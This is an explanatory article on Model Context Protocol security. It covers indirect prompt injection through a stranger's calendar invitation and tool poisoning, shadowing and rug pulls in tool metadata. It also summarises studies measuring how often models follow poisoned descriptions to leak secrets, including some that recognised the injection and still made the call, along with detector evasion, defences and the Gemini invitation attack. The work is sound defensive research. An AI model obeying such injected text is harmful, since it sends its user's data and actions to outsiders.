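# Model Context Protocol tools as a security boundary: trust in metadata, provenance of data, and safeguards for read, write and execute tools

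## How the Model Context Protocol brings other people's text to a model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software such as calendars, customer databases, mail and command shells. A language model on its own only produces text. With MCP, the application around the model can give it a list of tools, forward its requests to use them, and pass back the results. A developer writes one program to offer a service, and any application that supports MCP can connect to it. The AI company Anthropic released MCP as an open-source framework in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, security guidance published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in May 2026, calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services, with users in finance, law and software development.

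Most figures on MCP's use come from parties with a stake in it. In their release post of 28 July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) count close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the number above 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. It also reports that the connectors directory of Claude, the company's assistant, lists over 950 servers and that millions of people use them every day. Downloads include automated builds, so they are a poor measure of the number of users. Companies including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Figma publicly backed the July release, which is better evidence of the protocol's reach.

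### One request, step by step

A salesperson, for example, might use an assistant with four tools. `list_events` reads her calendar, `get_contact_notes` fetches notes from the CRM (her firm's database of customer dealings), `send_email` sends mail from her address, and `run_command` runs commands on her laptop. Each tool comes from a different server, which in MCP means a program that offers tools and data. The assistant application is the host. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector that talks only to that server.

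Before the model can use any tools, the host has to find out which ones the servers offer. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, an input schema that defines the arguments, and optionally annotations that label how the tool behaves. The host places this tool metadata in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output.

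The salesperson now asks what she has on tomorrow and what she should know about the people she is meeting. The model proposes calling `list_events` with tomorrow's date as the argument, but nothing has happened outside the application yet. The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses them based on its reading of the context. The host's developers decide whether to involve the user. If the host allows the call, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The calendar server looks up her appointments and returns them in a tool result.

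The host then adds the result to the context that already holds her question and the metadata. A result can contain text, images, audio, links or structured data. Clients should also pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. Once the appointments are in the context, the model proposes calling `get_contact_notes` for tomorrow's customer, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer.

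Each server acts with the salesperson's rights. For a remote server, the client can obtain an access token through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing her password. A local server that exchanges messages with the client over standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The calendar and CRM servers can read what her accounts can read, the mail server writes in her name, and `run_command` can do whatever her login on the laptop can do, unless someone has confined it.

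### A stranger's invitation

Suppose a stranger sends the salesperson a meeting invitation for tomorrow. The description field contains an agenda and an instruction for any assistant that reads it to fetch the notes on a certain customer and email them to an outside address. Her calendar service files the invitation with her other appointments. When she asks about tomorrow, `list_events` correctly returns it as one of tomorrow's events.

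This is indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else. The stranger never talks to the assistant and needs no access to any of the servers, all four of which are honest. (A dishonest server could put such instructions in its tool descriptions, an attack known as tool poisoning.) By the time the model has read the calendar and the customer notes, its context holds text from a good many people:

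| Text in the context | Who wrote it | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions of the assistant | The host's developers | Part of the application |
| Question about tomorrow | The salesperson | She typed it |
| Metadata of the four tools | The developers of the four servers | `tools/list` |
| Her own appointments | The salesperson and her colleagues | Result of `list_events` |
| Description of the invitation | The stranger | Result of `list_events` |
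| Notes on the customer | The sales team, perhaps with passages pasted from the customer's mail | Result of `get_contact_notes` |

If the model follows the instruction, it proposes `send_email` with the notes as the body, and the mail server sends them in the salesperson's name. The model may well ignore the instruction; that depends on the model and its host, not on the protocol. But the stranger, who has no rights in the CRM or the mailbox, needs only one success to use both. The risk is greater with `run_command`. In a post from March 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) write that any agent with unrestrained shell access "sits one injected instruction away from exfiltration", whether the shell came through MCP or the host's developers built it in. In their view, MCP's own contribution is to make it easy for users to combine tools from several servers.

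Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, because it holds authority from one party and another party tricks it into using that authority. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term more narrowly, for a proxy server that connects many MCP clients to one outside service and identifies itself to that service under a single fixed ID. A user approves the proxy once, and the service stores a cookie in her browser to record the approval. An attacker then registers a client with the proxy and sends her a link. When she opens it, her browser sends the cookie, the service skips its consent screen, and the proxy sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and accesses the service as the user.

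The prescribed remedy is for the proxy to ask for the user's consent for every new client before it contacts the outside service. This fixes the vulnerability in the proxy but doesn't protect the salesperson, because her assistant, servers and tokens are all legitimate. Authorization establishes whether a client may call a tool for a user, and her assistant is allowed to make every call the stranger wants.

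A trust boundary is a line where someone has to check data or requests before they cross, because the two sides do not deserve equal trust. MCP has a fairly clear one between client and server. Messages cross it in a fixed format, often with a token, and either end can refuse them. The protocol's designers also meant to keep servers apart. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the full history stays with the host.

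However, the same page makes the host responsible for aggregating context across its clients. The host combines text from all four connections, and the model reads all of it before choosing the arguments for any server. A sentence from the calendar can therefore determine what reaches the mail server, even though the two servers never exchange messages. The host can label a passage as a result of `list_events`, but this does not distinguish the salesperson's own entries from the stranger's, because the same result contains both. MCP defines optional labels for a result's content, but they cover its intended audience, priority and last modification time, not its author.

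### The revision of 28 July 2026

In May 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate for what they called the largest revision of the protocol since its launch, and they finished the revision on 28 July. Its main purpose was to make servers easier to scale. Previously, a client opened its connection to a remote server with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client had to attach to every later request. The client then had to keep using the same running copy of the server, unless all copies shared a store of sessions. The new version is stateless, with no handshake or session. Each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it.

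Requests to remote servers now also name the method and the tool in their HTTP headers, so a gateway (a checkpoint on the network between client and server) can block a call without opening the message body. A firm could use this to stop certain staff from using `send_email`. A gateway that reads only the headers can identify the tool being called but not what prompted the call.

A server that needs to remember something between calls can no longer rely on the session. Instead, it can return a handle, an identifier such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The maintainers regard this as an improvement on hidden session data because the model can see the handle and carry it from tool to tool. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who has spent two years building agent systems on MCP, regards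 the handle as a new target. Kale points out that because the handle is a string in the conversation, an injected instruction in a support ticket could expose it to an attacker who never accesses the server.

How far the objection applies depends on the server. Under the security guide, a server with authorization must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity, and it should tie each handle to the user it was created for. A server that does both will reject a stranger who presents a stolen handle. A server without authorization has no user to tie the handle to, so the handle works for anyone who holds it, which is exactly Kale's case. These checks don't help if the stranger gets the salesperson's assistant to use the handle instead of stealing it, because the call then comes from the right user with the right token and passes the ownership check.

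Another piece of state now travels through the client. Suppose the mail server needs the salesperson's confirmation before it writes to a new address. Earlier versions of the protocol let the server send her a question over an open connection. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server ends its reply with the question and, optionally, a string called `requestState` that encodes its progress. The client collects her answer and repeats the original call with the answer and the string attached. A malicious client could alter the string, so servers must treat it as input from an attacker. If the string affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, servers must protect its integrity cryptographically and reject any string that fails verification.

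Servers should also write the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request into the sealed string. These measures prevent its use by another person or for another request, but someone can still use the same valid string twice. A server that must carry out an action only once therefore has to keep its own record. The official Python library does part of this work by sealing each outgoing string and verifying each one that comes back, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation page *request_state*.

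The revision also forbids servers from asking the user questions except while processing a request from the client. The maintainers say every such prompt now traces back to something that users "(or their agent) started". That includes a call that the model makes because of the stranger's invitation, which can therefore still lead to a question.

Two of the changes to authorization protect clients that deal with several login services at once. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one of these services tries to make a client hand over a code that an honest service issued. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog therefore requires that, before redeeming a code, clients compare any issuer named in the response with the issuer they recorded earlier. Clients must also keep the credentials from each login service separate. To the same end, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security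 Considerations* (2026) requires a client to state which server it wants a token for. A server must reject tokens meant for anyone else and may not forward the client's token to another service. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, says the effect is that software is less likely to accept in one trust context what originated in another. These rules help against stolen and misdirected tokens, but the stranger's invitation involves neither.

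In January, before the revision, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) identified three weaknesses in the protocol's design: servers could claim permissions without any proof, servers could use a feature called sampling to request text from the host's model without any authentication of where the request came from, and trust spread implicitly from one server to another in hosts that used several. The maintainers have since deprecated sampling, although it will keep working for at least twelve months. The changelog lists no changes that address the other two weaknesses, and the stranger relies on the spread of trust between servers.

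### The checks left to implementers

In the specification, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice that implementers may set aside for good reason. The checks relevant to the salesperson's case fall into these two groups as follows.

| Check | Who makes it | Status since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The token names this server as its audience | Server | Must, if the server uses authorization, which is optional |
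| The login service is the expected one | Client | Must, when the response names an issuer |
| Nobody has altered `requestState` | Server | Must, unless tampering can only make the request fail |
| A state handle belongs to the caller | Server | Should |
| The user can refuse a tool call | Host | Should |
| The user sees a call's arguments before they leave | Client | Should |
| Someone validates a result before the model reads it | Client | Should |

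The requirements mostly concern tokens and sealed strings, which a program can check. The rules about what a text means are all recommendations, so a host could meet every requirement in the table and still read the invitation, fetch the notes and mail them out without asking the salesperson.

Kale argues more broadly that the July revision moved enforcement from the protocol to developers and their endpoints. That is fair for state, but the protocol had enforced little against injected text to begin with. Human approval, the display of arguments and the validation of results were only recommendations in the first version of the tools page, which the Model Context Protocol (2024) project published in November 2024. The NSA quotes the project's admission that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and adds that many implementations leave out authentication altogether.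 A scan by the security firm Censys in late April 2026, which Kale cites, found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet, but it does not show how many would have given a stranger access.

The Model Context Protocol page on tools does include one requirement about the text itself. Since 2024, servers have had to "sanitize tool outputs", but the page does not define the term. Programmers know which characters are dangerous in output sent to a web browser or a database, and how to neutralise them. The stranger's instruction, however, consists of ordinary words in a field meant for ordinary words. A calendar server that removed the description would withhold part of what the salesperson asked for, but returning it in full, as the server is meant to do, delivers the attack.

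## Whether to trust a tool's description

The stranger's invitation had no effect until the salesperson asked about her calendar. A tool's description reaches the model before she types her first question, and the model uses it whenever it chooses a tool or fills in an argument.

Suppose she connects a fifth server, which converts currencies. Its description explains the conversion, then adds a rule that all outgoing mail must pass through a certain address. The next day she asks the assistant to email a quote to a customer. The model never calls the converter because the task needs no conversion, but the rule is still in the context when the model fills in the recipient for `send_email`, and the quote may go to the address in the rule. The mail server receives an ordinary request from the right user, and the converter's log is empty.

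A model can't ignore all instructions in tool descriptions, because legitimate descriptions often contain them. A developer may write that dates need a certain format, or that the model should list a folder's files before reading one, and the tools only work if the model follows these instructions. But nothing in the protocol indicates that a currency converter's description shouldn't include rules about email.

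### Attacks through metadata

The security company Invariant Labs first demonstrated tool poisoning in April 2025. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), hidden instructions in a tool's description made two widely used hosts, Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor, leak data. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack with a tool that adds two numbers. Its description tells the model to read files containing credentials and pass their contents as an extra argument. In this version the model does call the poisoned tool, and the call itself sends the data out while the user sees a sum.

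An attacker can also place the instructions in the input schema, which contains a short description of each argument. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on threat intelligence for MCP, calls this full schema poisoning and notes that it affects how the model fills in a call. A reviewer who reads only the tool's main description will miss it.

Unlike the addition tool, the currency converter does its harm through another server's tool. Researchers call this shadowing or implicit tool poisoning. This attack is harder to trace because a log of tool calls shows only the legitimate mail tool. It also bypasses any limits on what the converter itself may do.

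In a rug pull, the server changes after the user has approved it. *MCPXKIT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for analysing MCP security, also credits Invariant Labs with proposing this attack. The change can be in the metadata, as when an update adds the rule about mail to a converter that has worked as expected for months. It can also be only in the server's code. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. Most defences examine only the metadata text, so they would not detect a change in the code.

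Bhatt and his co-authors use "tool poisoning" for something else, a malicious tool that copies the name and description of a trusted one. That is impersonation, and it can work without any instruction to the model. A description can even win calls by advertising: *MCPThreatHive* cites research in which claims of priority tilted models towards an attacker's tool when a trusted alternative was available. (A false `readOnlyHint` label can likewise make a tool look safer than it is.)

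### The first measurements

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such attacks work by adding poisoned tools to the real tool lists of 45 live MCP servers and giving models harmless requests. It tested 20 settings, counting some models twice, with reasoning on and off. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, though its breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497. An attack succeeded if the model proposed a harmful call to a legitimate tool. This happened in 36.5% of valid responses on average, and the highest rate was 72.8%, for o1-mini. Every model refused less than 3% of the time.

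Attacks like the converter's, which leave the user's request in place and alter one argument, were the most successful, at 46.7%. Background rules that made the model call a different tool worked in 26.7% of cases. The gap is probably because a call with one altered argument is otherwise what the user asked for, so little marks it as an attack. Wang and colleagues were testing for stealth, so they counted the attack as a failure if the model called the poisoned tool itself. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, so the success rates leave out some behaviour that a user would hardly consider safe.

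More capable models often did worse. Qwen3-8b followed the poisoned text in 14.0% of cases without reasoning and 41.8% with it, which the researchers attribute to better instruction-following. When they moved commands from InjecAgent, an older test of injected tool results, into tool descriptions, the same model with reasoning on followed only 0.1% of them. A command in a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a command in a description is one static text among many, with no indication of when it applies. A model's record against injected results is therefore a poor guide to how it handles metadata.

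*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of descriptions that redirect other tools. Its attacks succeeded between 7.4% and 84.2% of the time across 12 model settings. On o1-mini, they succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 59.5% for handwritten descriptions. The 84.2% figure needs some caution because it is for GPT-3.5-turbo, for which *MCP-ITP* reports 48.2% on the handwritten cases, while MCPTox reports between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of attack. Li's team also ran each setting only once.

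Both papers used models from 2025 or earlier. They ended their tests once the model proposed a call, so neither shows what would have happened if a host had executed it.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at the software company Dynatrace, did carry out the calls. They ran their tests on 22–24 July 2026 for a workshop paper due in November. They mainly wanted to know whether frameworks, the libraries developers use to build hosts, add any protection of their own. They tested eleven frameworks, including LangChain and Pydantic AI, and used OpenAI's plain programming interface as a twelfth, no-framework case. With 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations.

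Each run connected the model to an honest server with five tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned metadata. A shared folder held a planted secret. The model then received a harmless request. A separate web server, the canary, stood in for the attacker's address and logged whatever reached it.

A run counted as a success if either of two checks found a match. One searched the tool calls that the framework had dispatched for the canary's address, the secret or an attempt to read the planted file. The other searched the canary's log for a request that arrived during the run. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs (22.9%), but the evidence behind these successes varies a good deal. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

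| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatched tool call only | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| Request reached the canary without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| Secret reached the canary | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

Confirmed theft of the secret therefore occurred in 2.8% of valid runs, which probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs with only a dispatched call, the model had called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but sent nothing on to the canary. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the arguments contained. In another 290 runs, the model only read the planted file, and nothing left the machine. A real attacker would have obtained data in between 2.8% and 22.9% of valid runs, and the study's data are not enough to narrow that range.

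The measurement looks sound. Shaikh and Montaruli checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and a second full run changed the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points, although the verdict changed for 6.5% of individual combinations.

The choice of model affected the attack success rate far more than any other factor. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's three newest models in the test all stayed below 2%, compared with 12.5% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Greater capability therefore does not always bring greater exposure, although MCPTox had suggested that it does. It can, however, as Mistral Large 3 failed in 43.7% of runs and its predecessor in 21.6%. The researchers consider each provider's investment in alignment the most plausible cause of the differences between models. They also acknowledge that some models'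 training data may have included similar attacks, because the test scenarios come from published techniques.

A low failure rate isn't always evidence of resistance. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 runs and issued 223 refusals that cited the poisoned description, which is fairly convincing evidence that it resisted the attacks. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 3.6%, yet a model of the same name reached 70.9% in MCPTox. The attacks and the definitions of success differ, but R1 may also have rarely completed a tool call in this set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the models did their ordinary tasks without poisoning, so this explanation is untested. Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee safety either. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

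Nine of the twelve frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, and the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name in 14 scenarios. The study counted the 250 affected runs as resistant, although they involved no model. Without them, Pydantic AI's rate would be 25.0%, close to the others. AG2's rate was 4.6% because its executor seldom completed the outgoing call, even when the model had requested it. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' source code and found that none of them checks the contents of tool descriptions.

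The nine averages are similar, but Llama 4 Maverick's rate differed by as much as 36.5 points between these frameworks. For LangChain, LlamaIndex, Google ADK, DSPy and smolagents, the researchers' own test code merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious definition when names clashed, because the frameworks' adapters would otherwise fail or drop one of the definitions. The results therefore don't show how these five frameworks would have handled a duplicate name themselves, and some might have blocked the attack by accident, as Pydantic AI did.

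Huang and colleagues tested seven finished hosts in November 2025 and argue the opposite, that protection depends more on the choice of host than on the choice of model. But they used mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their tests reveal little about how much models differ. The two studies are compatible if finished hosts add approval dialogs and other checks that bare frameworks lack.

Success rates also varied by type of attack. Attacks on how the model fills in a tool's parameters succeeded most often, at 51.9%. Instructions in descriptions, a broad class covering 26 of the 45 scenarios, succeeded 27.2% of the time, and instructions in annotations 24.3%. *MCPThreatHive* lists invisible characters as a way to poison a description, but in these tests they failed in all 209 runs that used them.

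Attacks using tools supposedly registered mid-session succeeded in 3.8% of runs, but this low rate is weak evidence about rug pulls because the scenario's text just claimed that the registration had happened. Each run consisted of a single user request, so the study barely tests attacks that build up over a conversation. It measured only data theft, not damage such as altered or deleted records, and covered 12 of about 50 frameworks that support MCP.

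### What each defence misses

The least demanding defence is to scan descriptions before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instructions to use a tool or web address, encoded content, and text longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions from ten public servers. The check for instructions accounted for all 20 rejections but also caused most of the false alarms, because six of the nine flagged descriptions legitimately directed the model to a neighbouring tool. At that rate, the scanner would raise three or four false alarms on a host with 50 honest tools.

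The 25 scenarios that got past the scanner placed their text outside the description, phrased it as a policy, used another language or hid it in invisible characters. They include attacks on parameters, the most successful class in the study, and instructions in Chinese or German that present the theft as a compliance duty, which worked in 66.0% of runs. The number of scenarios a scanner rejects is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it prevents.

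A determined attacker can also revise a description until it passes. When Li and colleagues optimised their descriptions against one detector, a different detector using o1-mini flagged 31.4% of them, compared with 77.4% of the handwritten ones. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, flagged 1.0% of the optimised descriptions and 17.2% of the handwritten ones. Scanning will catch careless attackers and may also flag some honest developers' descriptions, but passing a scan is weak evidence that a description is safe.

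Pinning addresses rug pulls. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the tool's definition, and compares it with the hash of the definition it receives later. Any edit changes the hash, so the host can ask for approval again. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that does this. All twelve entries request the tool list at most once per session, so the host would have to keep the hash between sessions. *MCPThreatHive* pointed out in April 2026 that the protocol offers no version pinning for descriptions.

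A matching hash proves that a tool's description is unchanged, but not that it is harmless. If the converter's description already contained the rule about mail when the salesperson approved it, the hash will keep matching. The wallpaper tool also passes, because only its code changed. Every legitimate edit to a description triggers a warning, and a user who has to approve every corrected typo will soon stop reading the changes.

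Refusing duplicate names, as Pydantic AI does, would stop the 14 scenarios that reuse an honest tool's name, and it requires no judgement about language. It may also block two honest servers whose tools happen to share a name. It would not stop the converter, because no other tool has its name and it can influence `send_email` without imitating it.

Bhatt and his co-authors propose signatures as a stronger form of pinning. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), the provider signs a tool's name, description, schema, version and permissions with a private key. The host verifies the signature with the provider's public key, shows the user the permissions and stores the approved version with its hash. The user must approve the tool again if its version number changes, or if its content changes under the same number. This works well against impersonation, because a tool that copies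 a trusted company's name can't produce that company's signature.

A signature establishes who wrote a description, but the converter's developer can also sign a description containing the rule about mail. ETDI also has trouble with its own example, the wallpaper tool. A provider can include a hash of the tool's interface in the signed definition, so that changing the interface forces a new version, but the tool can start uploading documents without changing its interface. The permissions would then have to stop it, and someone would have to enforce them on the machine where the tool runs. Bhatt and colleagues themselves list key management, slower calls and tiresome approval prompts among the drawbacks, and the scheme helps little until many providers and hosts adopt it.

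*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) moves the check from the tool to the server. The server publishes a signed statement of its identity and the sensitivity of data it may handle. Before making any call, the host verifies the statement against a fixed list of trusted signers. It also keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server, so the assistant could, for instance, search a mailbox but not delete it. In Metere's tests, the system denied all 27,025 distinct attempts to get a forbidden tool name past the list. The tests show that exact name matching works as intended, but they provide little evidence about protection against poisoned descriptions. Metere wrote the software and works for the company that offers it.

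Metere says the system doesn't stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, doesn't inspect content and doesn't detect later changes to a tool. It also leaves a gap for attacks like the converter's, because the host applies the list of permitted tools when the model makes a call, but the model still sees the server's full tool list when choosing what to call. A poisoned tool that isn't on the permitted list can therefore still affect `send_email`, since the attack never calls the poisoned tool. To close this gap, a host would have to remove forbidden tools before the model reads their descriptions, though the model would still read the descriptions of permitted tools.

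### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations in five disclosures. The organisations rejected all five for the following reasons, as quoted in the paper.

| Report | Subject | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP development kit | Rug pulls | Hosts should review tool calls; a change notification is under the attacker's control |
| LangChain, first report | Authenticity of data | The library is meant to pass on MCP information exactly as it stands and is the wrong place for validation |
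| LangChain, second report | Tool inputs that skip schema validation | The behaviour is intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | The user configured the server as trusted and should vet it like any outside service |

AutoGen is a different project from AG2, the framework in the tests, so AutoGen's rejection doesn't concern the 4.6% result. The company deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

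Microsoft and deepset both assume that connecting a server means trusting it. This is largely reasonable for a server on the user's own machine. Such a server normally runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious one can read the user's files and send them elsewhere without a model's help, and a poisoned description adds little to what it can already do. The servers in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment ran locally, but a remote server could supply the same poisoned text.

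The argument is much weaker for a remote server. If the currency converter runs on someone else's computer, it receives only the amounts and currencies that the model sends it. It has no access to the salesperson's mailbox or customer database unless its description leads the model to use them on its behalf. By connecting it, she trusted it to convert currencies. Microsoft's and deepset's position extends that decision to cover every other tool in her assistant and every later version of the converter.

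A flaw in software that connects to a server can count as a vulnerability even if an attacker must control the server to exploit it. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists one such flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in mcp-remote, a widely used library for connecting to remote servers. According to *MCPThreatHive*, connecting to a malicious server allowed code to run on the user's machine.

Deepset's advice to vet servers is hard for users to follow. Unlike the documentation of an ordinary outside service, an MCP tool's description can change what the program using it does, so a user would have to read every description and schema field, then read them again after each update. Huang and colleagues count more than 18,000 servers on a single marketplace and cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning problems in 5.5%. Shaikh and Montaruli instead support their threat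 model with a survey in which 40.55% of remote servers lacked authentication. That is weaker evidence, since missing authentication lets strangers call a server but doesn't by itself let them rewrite its descriptions.

The developers of the MCP development kit have a better case for leaving the check to the host. The host has every server's tool list and can prompt the user, whereas each connector deals with only one server. If the host shows the salesperson the recipient before it sends her quote, she can notice the wrong address without reading the converter's description. But the specification only recommends such a step. Five of the seven hosts that Huang's team tested did not check metadata at all. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline displayed a call's arguments for approval, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long values in full, so an attacker can hide stolen data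 out of view.

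## Who wrote the data a tool returns

Even if a firm vetted every server it connects and pinned every tool description, a stranger's calendar invitation would still reach the model, because a trustworthy calendar server also returns appointments that other people created.

Shaikh and Montaruli point out that tool responses, like tool descriptions, enter the model's context without validation. Their attacker ran a malicious server, but an attacker can also exploit this lack of validation through an honest server, by getting text into a record that the server will later return.

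### Three questions about one result

When `list_events` returns the invitation, a careful host would check which server sent the result, whether anyone altered it on the way, and who wrote it. For a remote server, an encrypted connection covers the first two checks, because the server proves its identity with a certificate and the client detects any change made in transit. If the server also signed each result, the host could repeat both checks later, for example after the result had passed through a gateway.

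None of this identifies the writer. A signature on the whole result would cover the stranger's description too, but it would prove only that the calendar server sent those exact words. A developer who treats the result as safe because it came from the firm's own authenticated calendar has verified the sender without checking who wrote the text.

The calendar service usually has better information about who wrote an event, because it stores an organiser for each one. But MCP's labels don't cover authorship, so each server's developers decide whether to return the organiser and what to call the field. The host then has to know what that field means on each server.

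Even then, the host relies on the server's records, which can be wrong. An outsider can type any name into a form, and someone who steals a colleague's password writes under the colleague's name. It is often easier to establish how the text arrived than who wrote it. The person who filled in an anonymous web form may be unknown, but the database can record that the text came through that form. That is enough for many decisions, which depend only on whether the text came through a channel open to anyone.

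### Who can write where

The table describes typical arrangements, and some firms may have stricter ones. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through calendar entries and CRM records, as described below. The other rows are based on how such systems usually work.

| Source | Who can write to it | Free-text fields | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries | The user, colleagues, anyone who sends an invitation | Title, description, location | The user's email address and a calendar that accepts the invitation |
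| CRM notes and leads | Sales staff, import programs, visitors who fill in a web form | Notes, description, name, company | A public form, or an email that an employee will paste into a note |
| Support tickets | Customers and support staff | Subject, message, attachments | An email address or a customer account |
| Code issues | Project members and, on a public project, anyone with an account | Title, body, comments | A free account |
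| Database rows | Staff, and applications that save what their users type | Any text column, such as a username or delivery note | A form or profile page that feeds the table |
| API responses | The service's operator and whoever supplies its content | Names, reviews, descriptions | A listing, review or profile on the service |
| Error messages | The server's developers, plus whoever supplied the input that the message repeats | Repeated input, file names, replies from other services | A value that causes an error and appears in the message |

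An outsider can easily put text into most of these sources. People also tend to think of some of them as internal. A firm's order database sits behind its firewall, but customers write the delivery notes in it. Error messages are easy to overlook because a program generates them, but a message saying that a file could not be opened often includes the file's name, which an outsider may have chosen.

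### An invitation to Gemini

A published attack on Google's Gemini assistants closely resembles the stranger's invitation. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant while these products were in public use, targeting only their own accounts. Gemini reached the calendar through Google's built-in agents, and the paper doesn't discuss MCP, but the invitation's text takes the same path as in the salesperson's case.

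In their threat model, the attacker knows the victim's email address and can send an email, an invitation or a shared document. The attacker needs no special equipment and no expertise in attacking machine learning systems. In most of the demonstrations, the instructions were in the title of a meeting invitation and took effect after the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events.

Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting. They add that Google warns that the "known senders" option may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could put people off choosing it. The option also gives little protection against a boss, a spouse or a former friend, who may already be a known sender. In those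 cases the user could know who wrote the invitation and still have reason to distrust it.

Google had already separated the assistant's parts. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, home appliances and so on. Each agent's context is private, and no agent can start another. But the calendar agent has to report what it finds, including meeting titles, to the orchestrator. Instructions in a title could therefore make the orchestrator start a different agent once the user sent another message, such as "thanks". MCP also separates servers from one another, but data returned by one server can still lead the model to call a tool on another.

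The paper presents 14 scenarios in five classes: corrupting the current conversation, corrupting the assistant's long-term memory, misusing the calendar's own tools, starting other agents, and starting other apps on the phone. It rates the risk of each by combining its likelihood with its impact on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy.

| Risk rating | Demonstrated in the study | Described without a new demonstration |
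|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening the windows of a flat; streaming video of the user over Zoom; leaking email | A worm that spreads to the user's contacts |
| Very high | Leaking meeting titles | Phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; switching on a boiler; switching lights; locating the user | |
| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding events; downloading a file | |
| Low | | Disinformation through saved memory |

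Ten of the 14 scenarios are rated high or above, which is 71%, although the paper gives the figure as 73%. The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Every scenario except phishing received the same likelihood, "very likely", so the differences between them come almost entirely from the estimates of impact. The paper reports no success rates, so it shows that the attacks can work but not how often they do. Some demonstrations did less than their labels suggest. The one for leaking email sent out only one message's subject line, and the one for meetings sent six titles.

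The physical outcomes are harder to dismiss. A line of text from outside opened a window in a real home, through an assistant in which the calendar and the appliances were supposed to be separate. (A calendar attack that led to code execution comes up under "Protecting tools that run code".)

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deploy defences. In a statement printed in the paper, Google lists wider use of confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, better detection and removal of suspicious links, and classifiers that look for malicious instructions. Google says it tested these by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks and filmed them.

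The researchers estimate that five measures they propose would reduce all 14 risks to between very low and medium. They didn't test Google's fixes. One of their proposals takes the origin of data into account. After a tool has brought in outside data, the assistant would need the user's confirmation before starting another agent or app. The measures in Google's statement either limit what Gemini can do or check for suspicious wording, and as described there, none of them depends on who wrote the invitation.

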